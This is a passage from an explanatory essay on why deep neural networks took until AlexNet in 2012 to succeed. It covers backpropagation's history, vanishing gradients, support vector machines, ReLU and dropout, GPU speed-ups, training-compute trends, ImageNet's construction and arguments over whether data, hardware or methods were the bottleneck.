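Learning was slow, though. Papert describes another experiment from the same period in which a network needed 2,232 repetitions to learn exclusive-or. He thought people could reasonably be impressed that it learned at all or unimpressed that it took so long.

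### The method was older than 1986

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, worked out the backward calculation in 1970, a year after Minsky and Papert's book. He wanted to know how rounding errors affect the result of a long computation, which is mathematically the same as asking how each weight affects a network's error. According to Griewank, a chemical engineer had used the idea about five years before Linnainmaa thought of it. Linnainmaa had little influence on neural networks. He wrote his thesis in Finnish, published part of it in English in 1976, and did not present the method as an efficient way to find gradients.

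Paul Werbos had neural networks in mind when he worked on backpropagation. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, reports that Werbos says he developed the method in 1971 but could not get it published until about 1982. Liu also says that control theorists in the 1950s knew a technique that needed only a slight generalisation to become backpropagation. David Parker and Yann LeCun found versions independently, and Rumelhart and colleagues credit both. *Automatic Differentiation*, a 2015 survey, also says that backpropagation had several inventors and became popular mainly through Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 work.

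The missing method existed for at least sixteen years in a form that neural network researchers could have used. But few of those researchers remained to look for it, and the people who knew the method were mostly working on other problems.

### Why deep networks barely learned

In the worked example, the effect of w₁ was only a fifth of the effect of w₂. This gap grows with every layer. Each time the error signal goes back one layer, backpropagation multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the sigmoid. The slope y(1 − y) is greatest when y = 0.5, where it is 0.25. With weights near 1, the signal therefore shrinks to a quarter of its size or less at each layer. After eight layers it is at most

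0.25⁸ = 1/65,536 ≈ 0.000015

of its original size. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and the figure is the best case. If the units' outputs are around 0.9, the slope is 0.09, and eight layers leave about four billionths of the signal.

The last layers of such a network learn at a normal speed, while the weights in the first layers hardly change from their random starting values. This seriously limits the network because every later layer depends on the output of the first ones.

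Larger weights do not easily solve this problem. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights also push units towards 0 or 1, where the curve is nearly flat. If the product of weight and slope is above 1, the signal grows. When it grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, it is about 26 times larger after eight layers, and training becomes unstable. Real layers have many units, whose signals partly add up and partly cancel, so the exact figures vary, but the signal is still multiplied at each layer.

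Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed the problem in his 1991 German-language thesis. Most people in the field noticed only that extra layers did not help. In a later prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that many researchers concluded that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult. They say this conclusion was incorrect and that researchers really lacked labelled data and computing power.

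### What worked in the 1990s

The best networks of the period avoided part of the problem. At Bell Labs, LeCun and his colleagues began in the 1980s with handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. Their networks, known as LeNet, were convolutional, like the later AlexNet, so they needed far fewer weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 32-by-32 image needs 1,024 weights, while a detector for a 5-by-5 patch needs 25, which the network can reuse across the whole image. With fewer weights to learn, the network needs fewer examples. Each weight also gets an error signal from every position where the network uses it, and these signals add up.

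LeNet-5, the version LeCun and three colleagues described in 1998, had about 60,000 adjustable numbers, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. It misread just under 1% of the 10,000 digits in a standard test set. The first commercial cheque readers to use the Bell Labs technology appeared in 1996, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the slump.

By then neural networks were respectable again. Haigh recalls that AI textbooks had dropped them completely by the 1980s, but that by the mid-1990s students found them new and exciting. When he profiled Manchester University's AI group in 1994, two of its seven members worked on them. But recognizing digits is a small problem, with ten classes and tiny images, and neural networks worked that well on hardly anything else. Nobody could train networks with many layers, which should have been the most impressive.

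Neural networks were also awkward to use. Someone had to choose the number of layers, the number of units in each and the size of the training steps, usually by trial and error. Two runs that started from different random weights could produce different networks, and if the result was poor, it was hard to know whether the data, the design or bad luck was responsible.

### Why researchers preferred support vector machines

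A support vector machine has none of these problems. Given examples of two classes, it finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Finding this boundary is an optimization problem with no false minima, so the same data and settings always give the same answer.

A straight boundary cannot separate the cases of exclusive-or using x₁ and x₂ alone, but it can if the program also has the product x₁x₂ as an input. The rule "output 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is greater than 0.5" is correct in all four cases. The product does the job of the hidden unit in the table above without having to be learned. Support vector machines use a mathematical shortcut, called a kernel, to compare examples as if a great many such products were included as inputs, without computing each product.

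Support vector machines were also accurate. In the 1998 comparison by LeCun's group, they had error rates of 1.0 to 1.1% on handwritten digits, compared with 0.95% for LeNet-5. When artificially distorted digits were added to the training data, both methods had an error rate of 0.8%. On the evidence of the time, it was sensible to choose support vector machines, which gave nearly the same accuracy with much less trouble.

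The method had two weaknesses that mattered little for digits. In its basic form, it compares every pair of training examples: 1.8 billion pairs for 60,000 digits, but about 820 billion for the 1.28 million images of the ImageNet contest. It also does not learn features. Comparing raw pixels works for digits that are centred and all the same size, but for photographs people had to design the features first, as the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 did.

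### Pretraining, and why it turned out to be unnecessary

Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh revived interest in deep networks in 2006 by training them one layer at a time. The first layer learns to model images without labels by finding features from which it can roughly reconstruct them. Its weights then stay fixed while a second layer learns to model the first layer's outputs, and so on. Finally, the usual training with labels adjusts the whole network. Error signals don't have to cross several layers until this last stage, when the first layers have already learned useful features.

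Without any design specific to images, their network misclassified 1.25% of the standard handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine, the preferred method at the time, and about 1.5% for ordinary networks under the same restriction. The gain was small, but it was evidence that a deep network could be trained and could compete with support vector machines.

Six years later, AlexNet's designers left out unsupervised pretraining to keep their experiments simple. (Two networks in their contest entry were pretrained on all of ImageNet, but with labels.) *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says they expected unsupervised pretraining to help, particularly if networks grew and the supply of labelled images did not.

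Rough arithmetic suggests why networks trained for the ImageNet contest could skip pretraining. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so the contest's labels supplied nearly 13 million bits. The labels of Caltech 101's 9,000 pictures supplied about 60,000. When labels are that scarce, it makes sense to learn as much as possible from the pictures first. With 200 times as much information in the labels, ordinary training could find good features without pretraining. Pretraining later became standard for language models because they have far more text than anyone could label, but these models train all their layers at once by predicting the next word.

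### Better starting weights, better units and dropout

In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio asked how large the random starting weights should be. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of typical size 1, with random weights of typical size 0.01. The weights have random signs, so most of the sum cancels out, and its typical size is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. After five such layers only about 0.3% of the original signal is left. With weights of typical size 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, the signal keeps its size. The error signal on its way back depends on the number of outputs instead, so Glorot and Bengio compromised and set the variance of the weights (the square of their typical size) to

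2 / (number of inputs + number of outputs)

They tested this on networks with five hidden layers of tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The error fell from about 27% to 16% on computer-drawn shapes, but only from about 56% to 53% on small photographs. AlexNet's designers gave every layer weights of typical size 0.01 instead of using the formula, and they relied on a different type of unit.

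This was the rectified linear unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(z) = max(0, z)

A rectified unit's slope is exactly 1 for every positive input, so the slope doesn't shrink the signal as it passes back through eight active units. The slope of tanh is 1 only at zero and falls to 0.01 at an input of 3. But if a rectified unit's input is negative for every training image, its slope is always 0 and it never learns. To prevent this, AlexNet's designers started training with a positive constant added to the inputs of many units.

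Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton found that a four-layer network trained on small photographs reached a 25% training error six times faster with rectified units than with tanh units. They warned that the factor depends on the network, but said they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using the older units. AlexNet took five to six days to train, and at a sixth of that speed each attempt would have taken a month or more.

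Dropout addressed overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, too many for even ImageNet's labels to determine. For each training image, dropout switches off a random half of the hidden units in a layer, so each unit has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of other units. After training, all the units are on and their outputs are halved to compensate. AlexNet used dropout in two of its eight layers, which roughly doubled the number of training steps. Its designers reported "substantial overfitting" without dropout but gave no figure. They reported the same about training without shifted and mirrored copies of the images, so their paper does not show how much dropout alone contributed.

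### Could anyone have found these remedies in 1990?

None of these ideas required new mathematics. The rectified unit takes one line of code, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima used the same function in his neocognitron, a forerunner of convolutional networks. The rule for starting weights follows from school-level statistics, and LeCun and colleagues published a similar one in 1998. Dropout needs only random numbers. Pretraining is more complicated, but networks that learned to reconstruct their inputs already existed in the 1980s.

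Researchers would have found it much harder to discover the value of techniques such as rectified units and dropout when computers were slower and networks were smaller. Tanh units trained well enough on a small digit reader, so a researcher who tried rectified units might have seen little difference. Dropout would have doubled training time on computers that were already too slow, and it would have helped mainly with networks larger than anyone could run. Many researchers also believed that deep networks could not learn from random weights, so few had a reason to keep trying to train them that way.

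AlexNet's designers blame the delay on data and computing power, but they also say they could not have run their experiments with the old units. Both claims can be true if the better units mainly saved time. If computing power doubles every two years, a sixfold speed-up equals about five years of hardware progress. That estimate rests on one small network, but it suggests that finding the rectified unit in 1990 would have brought the result forward by several years rather than two decades.

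## When did data and computing power become sufficient?

Training one copy of AlexNet took 1.2 million labelled photographs and about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. An ordinary computer of the late 1990s would have needed at least decades to do that much arithmetic, and nobody published a checked collection of photographs on that scale until 2009.

### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

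Nvidia introduced the graphics processor, or GPU, in 1999 for video games. A game redraws the screen many times a second, and the computer can work on different areas of the screen separately. A GPU therefore has many small processing units that run at the same time. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few fast ones that work through their instructions in order.

Neural networks divide up in the same way. AlexNet's seventh layer has 4,096 units with 4,096 inputs each, and training handled 128 images at a time. The computer therefore had to calculate 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weighted sums, none of which needs the result of another. Together they make up one matrix multiplication:

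Z = W × X

W holds the 4,096 × 4,096 weights, X holds the inputs for the 128 images, and Z holds the sums. Computing Z takes about 2.1 billion multiplications, which a GPU can divide among its processing units. The backward pass also consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The GPU still has to compute the layers one after another.

GPUs lose much of their advantage if data has to keep moving on and off the card. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5% was arithmetic and the rest was copying. They therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and copied the examples over in large batches. This works well for neural networks because training uses the same weights repeatedly.

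### GPU computing from 2005 to 2009

Researchers had the idea of using GPUs for machine learning several years before AlexNet. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2005 paper on the subject by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard. In 2006, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard trained convolutional networks on GPUs to process documents.

Before Nvidia announced its CUDA platform in 2006, a programmer who wanted to use a GPU for anything but graphics usually had to express the calculation as graphics operations. With CUDA, programmers could instead write short programs called kernels, and the GPU would run many copies of a kernel in parallel on different pieces of the data.

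Nvidia hoped to sell CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, but investors were unimpressed. According to Understanding AI, which draws on a New Yorker article, Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008 (a bad year for most shares). Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. An observer judging by downloads in 2012 would have concluded that interest in GPU computing was fading.

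Raina and his colleagues at Stanford published the clearest early measurements of how much faster deep networks trained on a GPU than on a CPU. They used the layer-by-layer pretraining that Hinton's group had introduced in 2006, and timed how long one layer took to learn from a million examples. They compared an Nvidia GTX 280 GPU, which had 240 processing units, with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running Goto BLAS, the faster of two highly optimised software packages they tried.

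| Weights in the layer | CPU time | GPU time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 39 s | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

The paper's summary gives the speed-up as "up to 70 times", but much of that comes from the CPU slowing down on larger layers. The largest layer has 76 times as many weights as the smallest, and took the GPU 45 times as long and the CPU 252 times as long. The GPU was only about 10 times faster on networks whose units are each connected to just a patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, so "10 to 70 times" would be a fairer claim. A CPU with more cores would also have narrowed the gap.

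Even a tenfold speedup made a practical difference. Raina and colleagues estimated that other groups' recent networks of this type had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. With a GPU, Raina's group could train one with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks.

In 2008, Catanzaro and colleagues used GPUs to speed up support vector machines, the main rival to neural networks. Someone who noticed that GPUs were making machine learning faster would still have had to guess which method would gain the most.

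### How long would AlexNet have taken on an older computer?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how much computing goes into AI, puts AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Its general method, in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, is

training compute = operations in one forward pass × 3 × passes through the data × number of examples

The factor of 3 is there because each connection takes part in one calculation on the forward pass and two on the backward pass.

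AlexNet's published design gives the other numbers. Its layers have about 724 million connections in total, counting a shared weight once for every position where the network uses it. Each connection needs a multiplication and an addition, so one forward pass takes 1.45 billion operations. The team trained the network on 1.2 million images about 90 times over:

1.45 × 10⁹ × 3 × 90 × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷

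Calculating a training time from this requires the speed a computer actually reaches on such work, which is usually well below the maximum its maker advertises. The run times in the table above provide one measurement of that speed. The method used by Raina and colleagues needs about ten operations per weight for each example, so their CPU performed about 12 billion operations a second on the smallest layer. The other CPU speeds in the next table are extrapolated from that figure, assuming that CPU speed doubled every 18 months or every two years, which gives a range for each year.

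| Year | Machine | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | CPU | 1.2–12 million | 1,300–13,000 years |
| 1998 | CPU | 74–270 million | 56–200 years |
| 2005 | CPU | 1.9–3 billion | 5–8 years |
| 2009 | Dual-core CPU | 12 billion | 15 months |
| 2009 | One GTX 280 GPU | 80–260 billion | 3–9 weeks |
| 2012 | CPU | 34–48 billion | 4–5 months |
| 2012 | Two GTX 580 GPUs | 1 trillion | 5–6 days |

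The speed in the last row comes from AlexNet's actual training time. For the 2009 GPU, the lower speed is for the networks that took patches as input, and the higher one is for the largest layer. The figures in the early rows could easily be several times too high or too low, but even with any plausible correction, LeCun's group could not have trained AlexNet in 1998.

The training time on an ordinary CPU fell from at least half a century in 1998 to several years in 2005 and several months in 2012. GPUs cut it to weeks by 2009 and days by 2012. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's two GPUs were hundreds of times faster than a CPU, but the table implies they were only 20 to 30 times faster than a CPU of the same year running well-tuned software.

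Training time matters because researchers rarely get a design right the first time. A team with one machine can try about 65 designs a year if each run takes 5.5 days, but only two if each takes five months. Epoch's figure also covers only one network, while the 16.4% entry in the contest averaged the predictions of five, which would have taken about four weeks to train on the same two cards.

A wealthy laboratory could in principle have started earlier by using many computers. If a hundred PCs from 2005 could have divided the work perfectly, they would have needed only about three or four weeks. But each adjustment to the weights depends on the one before, which Raina and colleagues say makes the work hard to divide among separate machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* also notes that large clusters and GPUs each bring their own engineering complications.

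By 2012, budgets limited the size of training runs well before hardware did. Epoch AI simulated how large a training run could have been on the type of graphics card used to train AlexNet. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports that these cards could have trained even OpenAI's 2023 language model, though at very great expense. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 40 million times as much computing as training AlexNet.

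### AlexNet's hardware

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on two GTX 580 cards, which were made for gamers. Earlier, in 2009, after his group had used CUDA to train a speech recognition network, Hinton told Nvidia that he had just advised a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy its cards. He asked for a free one, but Nvidia refused.

Each card had 3 GB of memory, which was too little for the whole network. The team put half of the units on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers to limit communication time. The CPU prepared the next batch of shifted and mirrored images while the cards trained on the current one. A version trained on one card, with half as many feature detectors in each convolutional layer, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher.

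*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that the network's size was limited mainly by memory and by how long the researchers were willing to train it. They expected to get better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

### Training compute before and after 2010

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (95% confidence interval: 17 to 29 months), roughly as fast as chips were improving. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9 months). Annual growth rose from about 1.5-fold to more than fourfold.

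The early trend depends on only 19 systems over nearly six decades, which the researchers chose partly because they later proved important. The researchers also counted only the final training run of each system and expect most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. These weaknesses are too small to explain a difference between 21 months and six.

Newer estimates of the later rate are similar. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 notable models released since 2010 and reports growth of 4.4-fold a year in its text and 4.7-fold in its results table, which correspond to doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

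Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, as chips did not suddenly start to improve that fast. *Training compute of frontier AI models* tentatively suggests that there was a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, when experiments were small compared with the computing power available. Developers then found that larger networks gave better results and quickly caught up with what the hardware allowed. If that is correct, the faster growth was partly a lagging indicator, because researchers bought more computing power after seeing that it worked.

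Sevilla and colleagues' figures suggest that the change would have been hard to notice before AlexNet. They estimate a doubling every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2009, and adding seven systems from 2010 and 2011 shortens this only to 19.6 months, well within the margin of error. Two more years of data have little effect on a trend fitted to six decades. Individual systems might have given more of a hint, but the amount of computing they used varied enormously. In Epoch AI's list, a language model from September 2010 used about 150 times as much as a vision network from May of that year.

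When AlexNet appeared in 2012, nobody had charted the amount of computation used to train AI systems over time. Amodei and Hernandez published the first well-known chart in 2018, using 15 systems from 2012 onwards, and an addendum with older systems followed a year later. AlexNet's training computation would not have stood out on such a chart. Epoch estimates that a system from July 2012 that learned visual features without labels used 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, slightly more than AlexNet.

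### How large were the image collections?

Most computer vision datasets before ImageNet were small. They included MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits on which LeCun's group tested its networks, and the photographs used in PASCAL VOC, an annual contest in recognising and locating everyday objects.

| Dataset | Year | Images | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 70,000 | 10 |
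| Caltech 101 | 2004 | 9,000 | 101 |
| Tiny Images | 2008 | About 80 million | About 75,000 |
| ImageNet, autumn release | 2009 | 8.9 million | 10,184 |
| PASCAL VOC | 2010 | About 20,000 | 20 |
| ImageNet contest, training set | 2010 | 1.2 million | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, autumn release | 2011 | 15 million | About 22,000 |

Tiny Images came out a year before ImageNet and was much larger. But its pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, and their labels were the search terms a program had used to find them. Nobody had checked whether a picture found under "crane" showed a bird, a machine or neither. In 2008, researchers still lacked a large set of photographs with reliable labels and enough detail.

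The autumn 2009 release of ImageNet contained 8.9 million images, according to Krizhevsky and his colleagues, who also tested a network on it. That was already about seven times as many as the contest later used for training. Accounts of ImageNet often give its eventual size as its original size. Understanding AI, for example, describes a dataset of 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories as ready for publication in 2009.

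### How Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet

Li began the project after she moved to Princeton in January 2007. Irving Biederman, who studied human vision, had estimated that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, and she wanted a dataset that covered all the common ones. She took her list of categories from WordNet, a database that organises 140,000 English words by meaning. Her group removed the verbs, the adjectives and the nouns for things that can't be photographed, such as "truth", which left about 22,000 kinds of object.

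The group then used Google's image search to find candidate pictures for each category, and people checked whether each picture matched its category. Li had checked the 9,000 images of Caltech 101 herself in a few months, but at that pace 14 million would have taken her several centuries.

She planned to hire dozens of Princeton undergraduates instead. She and her graduate student Jia Deng made the task as quick as they could, for example by downloading the pictures in advance so the students would not have to wait. They calculated that it would still take more than 18 years.

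Amazon Mechanical Turk cut this to about two years. On this website, which Amazon had launched only a couple of years earlier, people around the world do small online tasks for small payments. Li could hire as many people as she needed and pay them only when she had work for them. Three people checked each of the 14 million images in the final dataset, for a total of 42 million checks, not counting rejected candidates. Paying the workers strained her laboratory's budget throughout.

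ImageNet therefore depended on the web, image search and a cheap way to hire many people for tiny tasks. Mechanical Turk was the last of these to arrive, so a similar project could hardly have started more than two or three years before Li's did. A group that started in 1995 and used undergraduates to label the pictures might not have finished before 2012, even if it had found the pictures.

### How did researchers receive it?

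Many of Li's colleagues doubted that the project was worthwhile. A few months into it, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". Her group presented ImageNet as a poster at the 2009 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in Miami, and she found this an anticlimax after years of effort. Most papers at such conferences are posters, so this wasn't a rejection, but it shows that the organisers saw nothing exceptional in the dataset.

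Some researchers believed in data before ImageNet came out, so Li's later statement that people "did not believe in data" is too strong. The AlexNet paper says researchers had widely recognised the shortcomings of small image collections, and cites a 2008 paper on the subject. It also mentions LabelMe, a collection of hundreds of thousands of images in which people had outlined the objects. Raina and colleagues pointed to studies from 2001 and 2007 in which simple language programs beat more complex ones because they could learn from far more text. However, few of the researchers who believed in data were prepared to spend years collecting it.

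### What could an observer have known in 2009?

By the end of 2009, an observer could have used the Stanford group's speed-ups, the price of a graphics card and the size of ImageNet to support the claim that a university group could soon train a network with tens of millions of weights on a million labelled photographs in weeks.

In 2009, an observer could measure how fast the supply of data and computing power was growing, but had no good way to measure how much a network would need to recognise objects well. We only know that 1.2 million photographs and 5 × 10¹⁷ operations were enough because AlexNet succeeded with them. As far as anyone knew then, the task could have required a hundred times more, which would have delayed the result by years.

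Raina and colleagues argued that networks with 100 million weights might bring very large improvements and that GPUs could make them practical, and they were right about both. But they wanted to train these networks on tens of millions of unlabeled images. A reader who followed their advice in 2009 might well have looked for more images like those in Tiny Images and ignored ImageNet's labels.

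## Which ingredient was the last to arrive?

Dropout was the last ingredient to arrive by date. By the end of 2009, ImageNet was out and a graphics card could train a large network in weeks. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio published their rule for setting a network's starting weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton still called dropout "recently-introduced" when they used it in 2012. But dropout takes only a few lines of code, and it seems unlikely that the lack of it held back the whole field. In most explanations, the cause of the delay is a shortage of data or computing power.

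### The case for data

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, argued in 2016 that data was the last to arrive. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, he took six well-publicised advances in AI and worked out how many years before each one the main algorithm was proposed and how many years before it the main dataset became available.

| Year | Advance | Algorithm (years earlier) | Dataset (years earlier) |
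|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Speech recognition | Hidden Markov model (10) | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts (3) |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search (14) | 700,000 grandmaster games (6) |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical translation (17) | Web and news text (0) |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | Mixture of experts (20) | 8.6 million documents (1) |
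| 2014 | Google's near-human object recognition | Convolutional network (25) | ImageNet (4) |
| 2015 | DeepMind's program plays Atari games | Q-learning (23) | Arcade Learning Environment (2) |

The average gap is about 18 years for the algorithms and under three for the datasets. Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets "might have been limiting factors".

He dated the two ingredients by different rules, though. He dated each algorithm from its first proposal, even though five of the six systems used what he calls a "variant" of it. He dated some datasets from their latest version, so Watson's documents count as one year old because their last update was the year before. If he had also dated algorithms from their latest version, their gaps would have been shorter too. Google's 2014 network has a gap of 25 years in the table, but it drew heavily on AlexNet, which was two years old.

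The gaps are also short partly because ImageNet and the Arcade Learning Environment are benchmarks, and nobody can set a record on a benchmark before it exists. The Atari games were decades old by 2015, and only a convenient way of running them was new.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Wissner-Gross started from successes, so his list could not include a dataset that no advance followed. Tiny Images, for example, offered 80 million pictures in 2008, and no comparable advance followed within three years. He also gave no dates for hardware. ImageNet and the Stanford group's measurements of neural networks on graphics processors both date from 2009, three years before AlexNet, so his method would make hardware look as decisive as data.

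His six cases are therefore weak evidence for a general rule. The argument for data is much stronger in object recognition, because nobody had a checked collection of a million photographs before 2009.

### The case for hardware

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for the way a research idea can succeed or fail depending on whether it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of its merit. Its main example is neural networks, whose large matrix multiplications soon overload the single channel through which an ordinary processor fetches data from memory.

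Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Hooker, most of those that went into operation, including the computers of Japan's Fifth Generation project, suited the logic programs of symbolic AI. A few groups made chips for neural networks, but each new version needed custom silicon. No consumers were there to pay for it, whereas millions of gamers paid for graphics processors.

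Programming languages also favoured symbolic AI. LISP and Prolog handled logical expressions well, and students of AI had to learn one or both. Hooker finds no language well suited to neural networks before Matlab in 1992, and no adequate supply of software for them until the 2000s.

LeCun (2019) likewise called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware" in *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk to chip designers. His first example was Rosenblatt's perceptron, which stored its weights in potentiometers, the kind of component used in volume knobs, and turned them with motors.

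Hooker exaggerates when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with several layers on ordinary processors. She cites a Google network of 2012 that learned to recognise cats using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors. So ordinary processors could do the work if a laboratory could afford enough of them. The comparison also exaggerates the advantage of graphics processors. It implies that each one was worth about 4,000 cores, while tests on single machines found advantages of 10 to 70 times. Dividing Google's work among so many machines probably accounts for much of the difference.

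*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues more broadly that general methods that can use more computing power overtake programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a task. Building in that knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off while computing gets cheaper. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

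Sutton and Wissner-Gross both discuss Deep Blue's victory in their essays. Sutton credits massive search on special hardware and does not mention the collection of grandmaster games, while Wissner-Gross gives the age of the collection and does not mention the hardware. Neither asks how well Deep Blue would have played without the ingredient he leaves out.

Sutton's lesson fits the defeat of hand-designed features in 2012, but someone who accepted it in 2000 would not have known whether that defeat would take five years or fifty. AlexNet also fits the lesson less neatly than he suggests. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* argues that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, so the network needed "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the missing data. The convolutional layers supplied some of that knowledge, because they are built on the assumption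 that nearby pixels belong together and that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in a picture.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Data, computers and methods all improved between 1989 and 2012, so it is hard to separate their effects by looking at history. In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment in which he rebuilt the digit reader that LeCun's group had published in 1989 and then improved it with techniques from the next 33 years.

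The original network had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation, while Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from the MNIST collection to the same size. His copy misread 4.09% of 2,007 test digits, compared with 5.0% for the original. He then changed the methods, the amount of data, or both.

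| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Later methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The later methods cut errors by about 60%, while seven times as much data cut them by a third. The most useful changes were training on copies of the images shifted by a pixel, which cut the error from 3.59% to 2.19%, and adding dropout, which accounted for most of the further fall to 1.59%. Putting rectified units into the original network made no substantial difference.

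The improved network took almost four times as long to train, which would have meant nearly 12 days in 1989, although Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe the gain from better methods as needing no extra computing. Using extra data required even more computing. Karpathy's run with 50,000 images made 100 passes through them, about 30 times as many training steps as the original, and would have taken three months on the 1989 workstation.

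A patient researcher with hindsight could therefore have built a much better digit reader in 1989, though it would still only have read digits. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would take a larger network and a bigger computer.

AlexNet's designers did the reverse and took parts out of a network that worked. The one-card version's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points higher. Removing a step that damps a unit's output when its neighbours respond strongly also raised the error by 1.2 points, and using a simpler way of summarising neighbouring outputs raised it by 0.3. If these effects add up, a network with all three changes would have had an error of about 19.7% on the 2010 contest's images, still about 6 points below the best earlier result of 25.7%.

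Those three tests cover the less important parts. Krizhevsky and his colleagues ranked rectified units as the most important feature of the design, but gave no error rate for AlexNet without them. They also did not train the network on only a fraction of the photographs, which would have been the most direct test of the data explanation.

Erdil and Besiroglu compared AlexNet with later networks tested on ImageNet. They fitted a model in which

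accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid curve. C rises with training compute and D with the number of training images, and both can also rise over the years as methods improve. Here accuracy means the share of images for which a network's single best guess is correct. With their estimates, AlexNet's accuracy comes out at 0.71 × 0.86, or about 61%. Ten times as much compute would have raised it to 66%, but ten times as many images only to 62%.

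After 2012, a shortage of computing power seems to have held back object recognition more than a shortage of data did. The estimate for data is uncertain because the researchers had too few networks to determine it without extra assumptions. The model also starts from AlexNet, so it doesn't show what would have happened with the 9,000 pictures of Caltech 101.

Erdil and Besiroglu then divided the credit for later progress among methods, compute and data. Each one's share depends on the order of the upgrades, so they averaged over every possible order. For the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 (2015), they gave 65% of the credit to better methods and 35% to more compute. Data got none because both networks used the same amount. For the improvement from AlexNet to a much later and larger network, they gave 42% to methods, 44% to compute and 15% to data.

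Their paper also cites an experiment by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained newer networks and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet. That reduction equals eight to eleven years of hardware progress if processors double in speed every 18 to 24 months. An ordinary processor of 2005 would have needed years to train AlexNet. With the methods of 2019, it might have matched AlexNet's accuracy in six to nine weeks, though it would still have needed the ImageNet dataset.

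This is the best evidence that missing methods contributed to the delay. But researchers found many of those methods by running experiments on fast graphics processors, and they probably could not have found them all on the computers of 2005.

### Methods that help only large networks

Some methods are worse than others on small problems but better on large ones. Suppose one method needs 1,000 × N operations to learn from N examples and another needs N². With 100 examples, the second needs a tenth as many operations as the first, so a researcher who had only ever had 100 examples would have chosen it. With a million examples, it needs a thousand times as many.

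Recent work on language models suggests this matters a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs. The LSTM, the standard choice before 2017, reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gives a factor of 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023.

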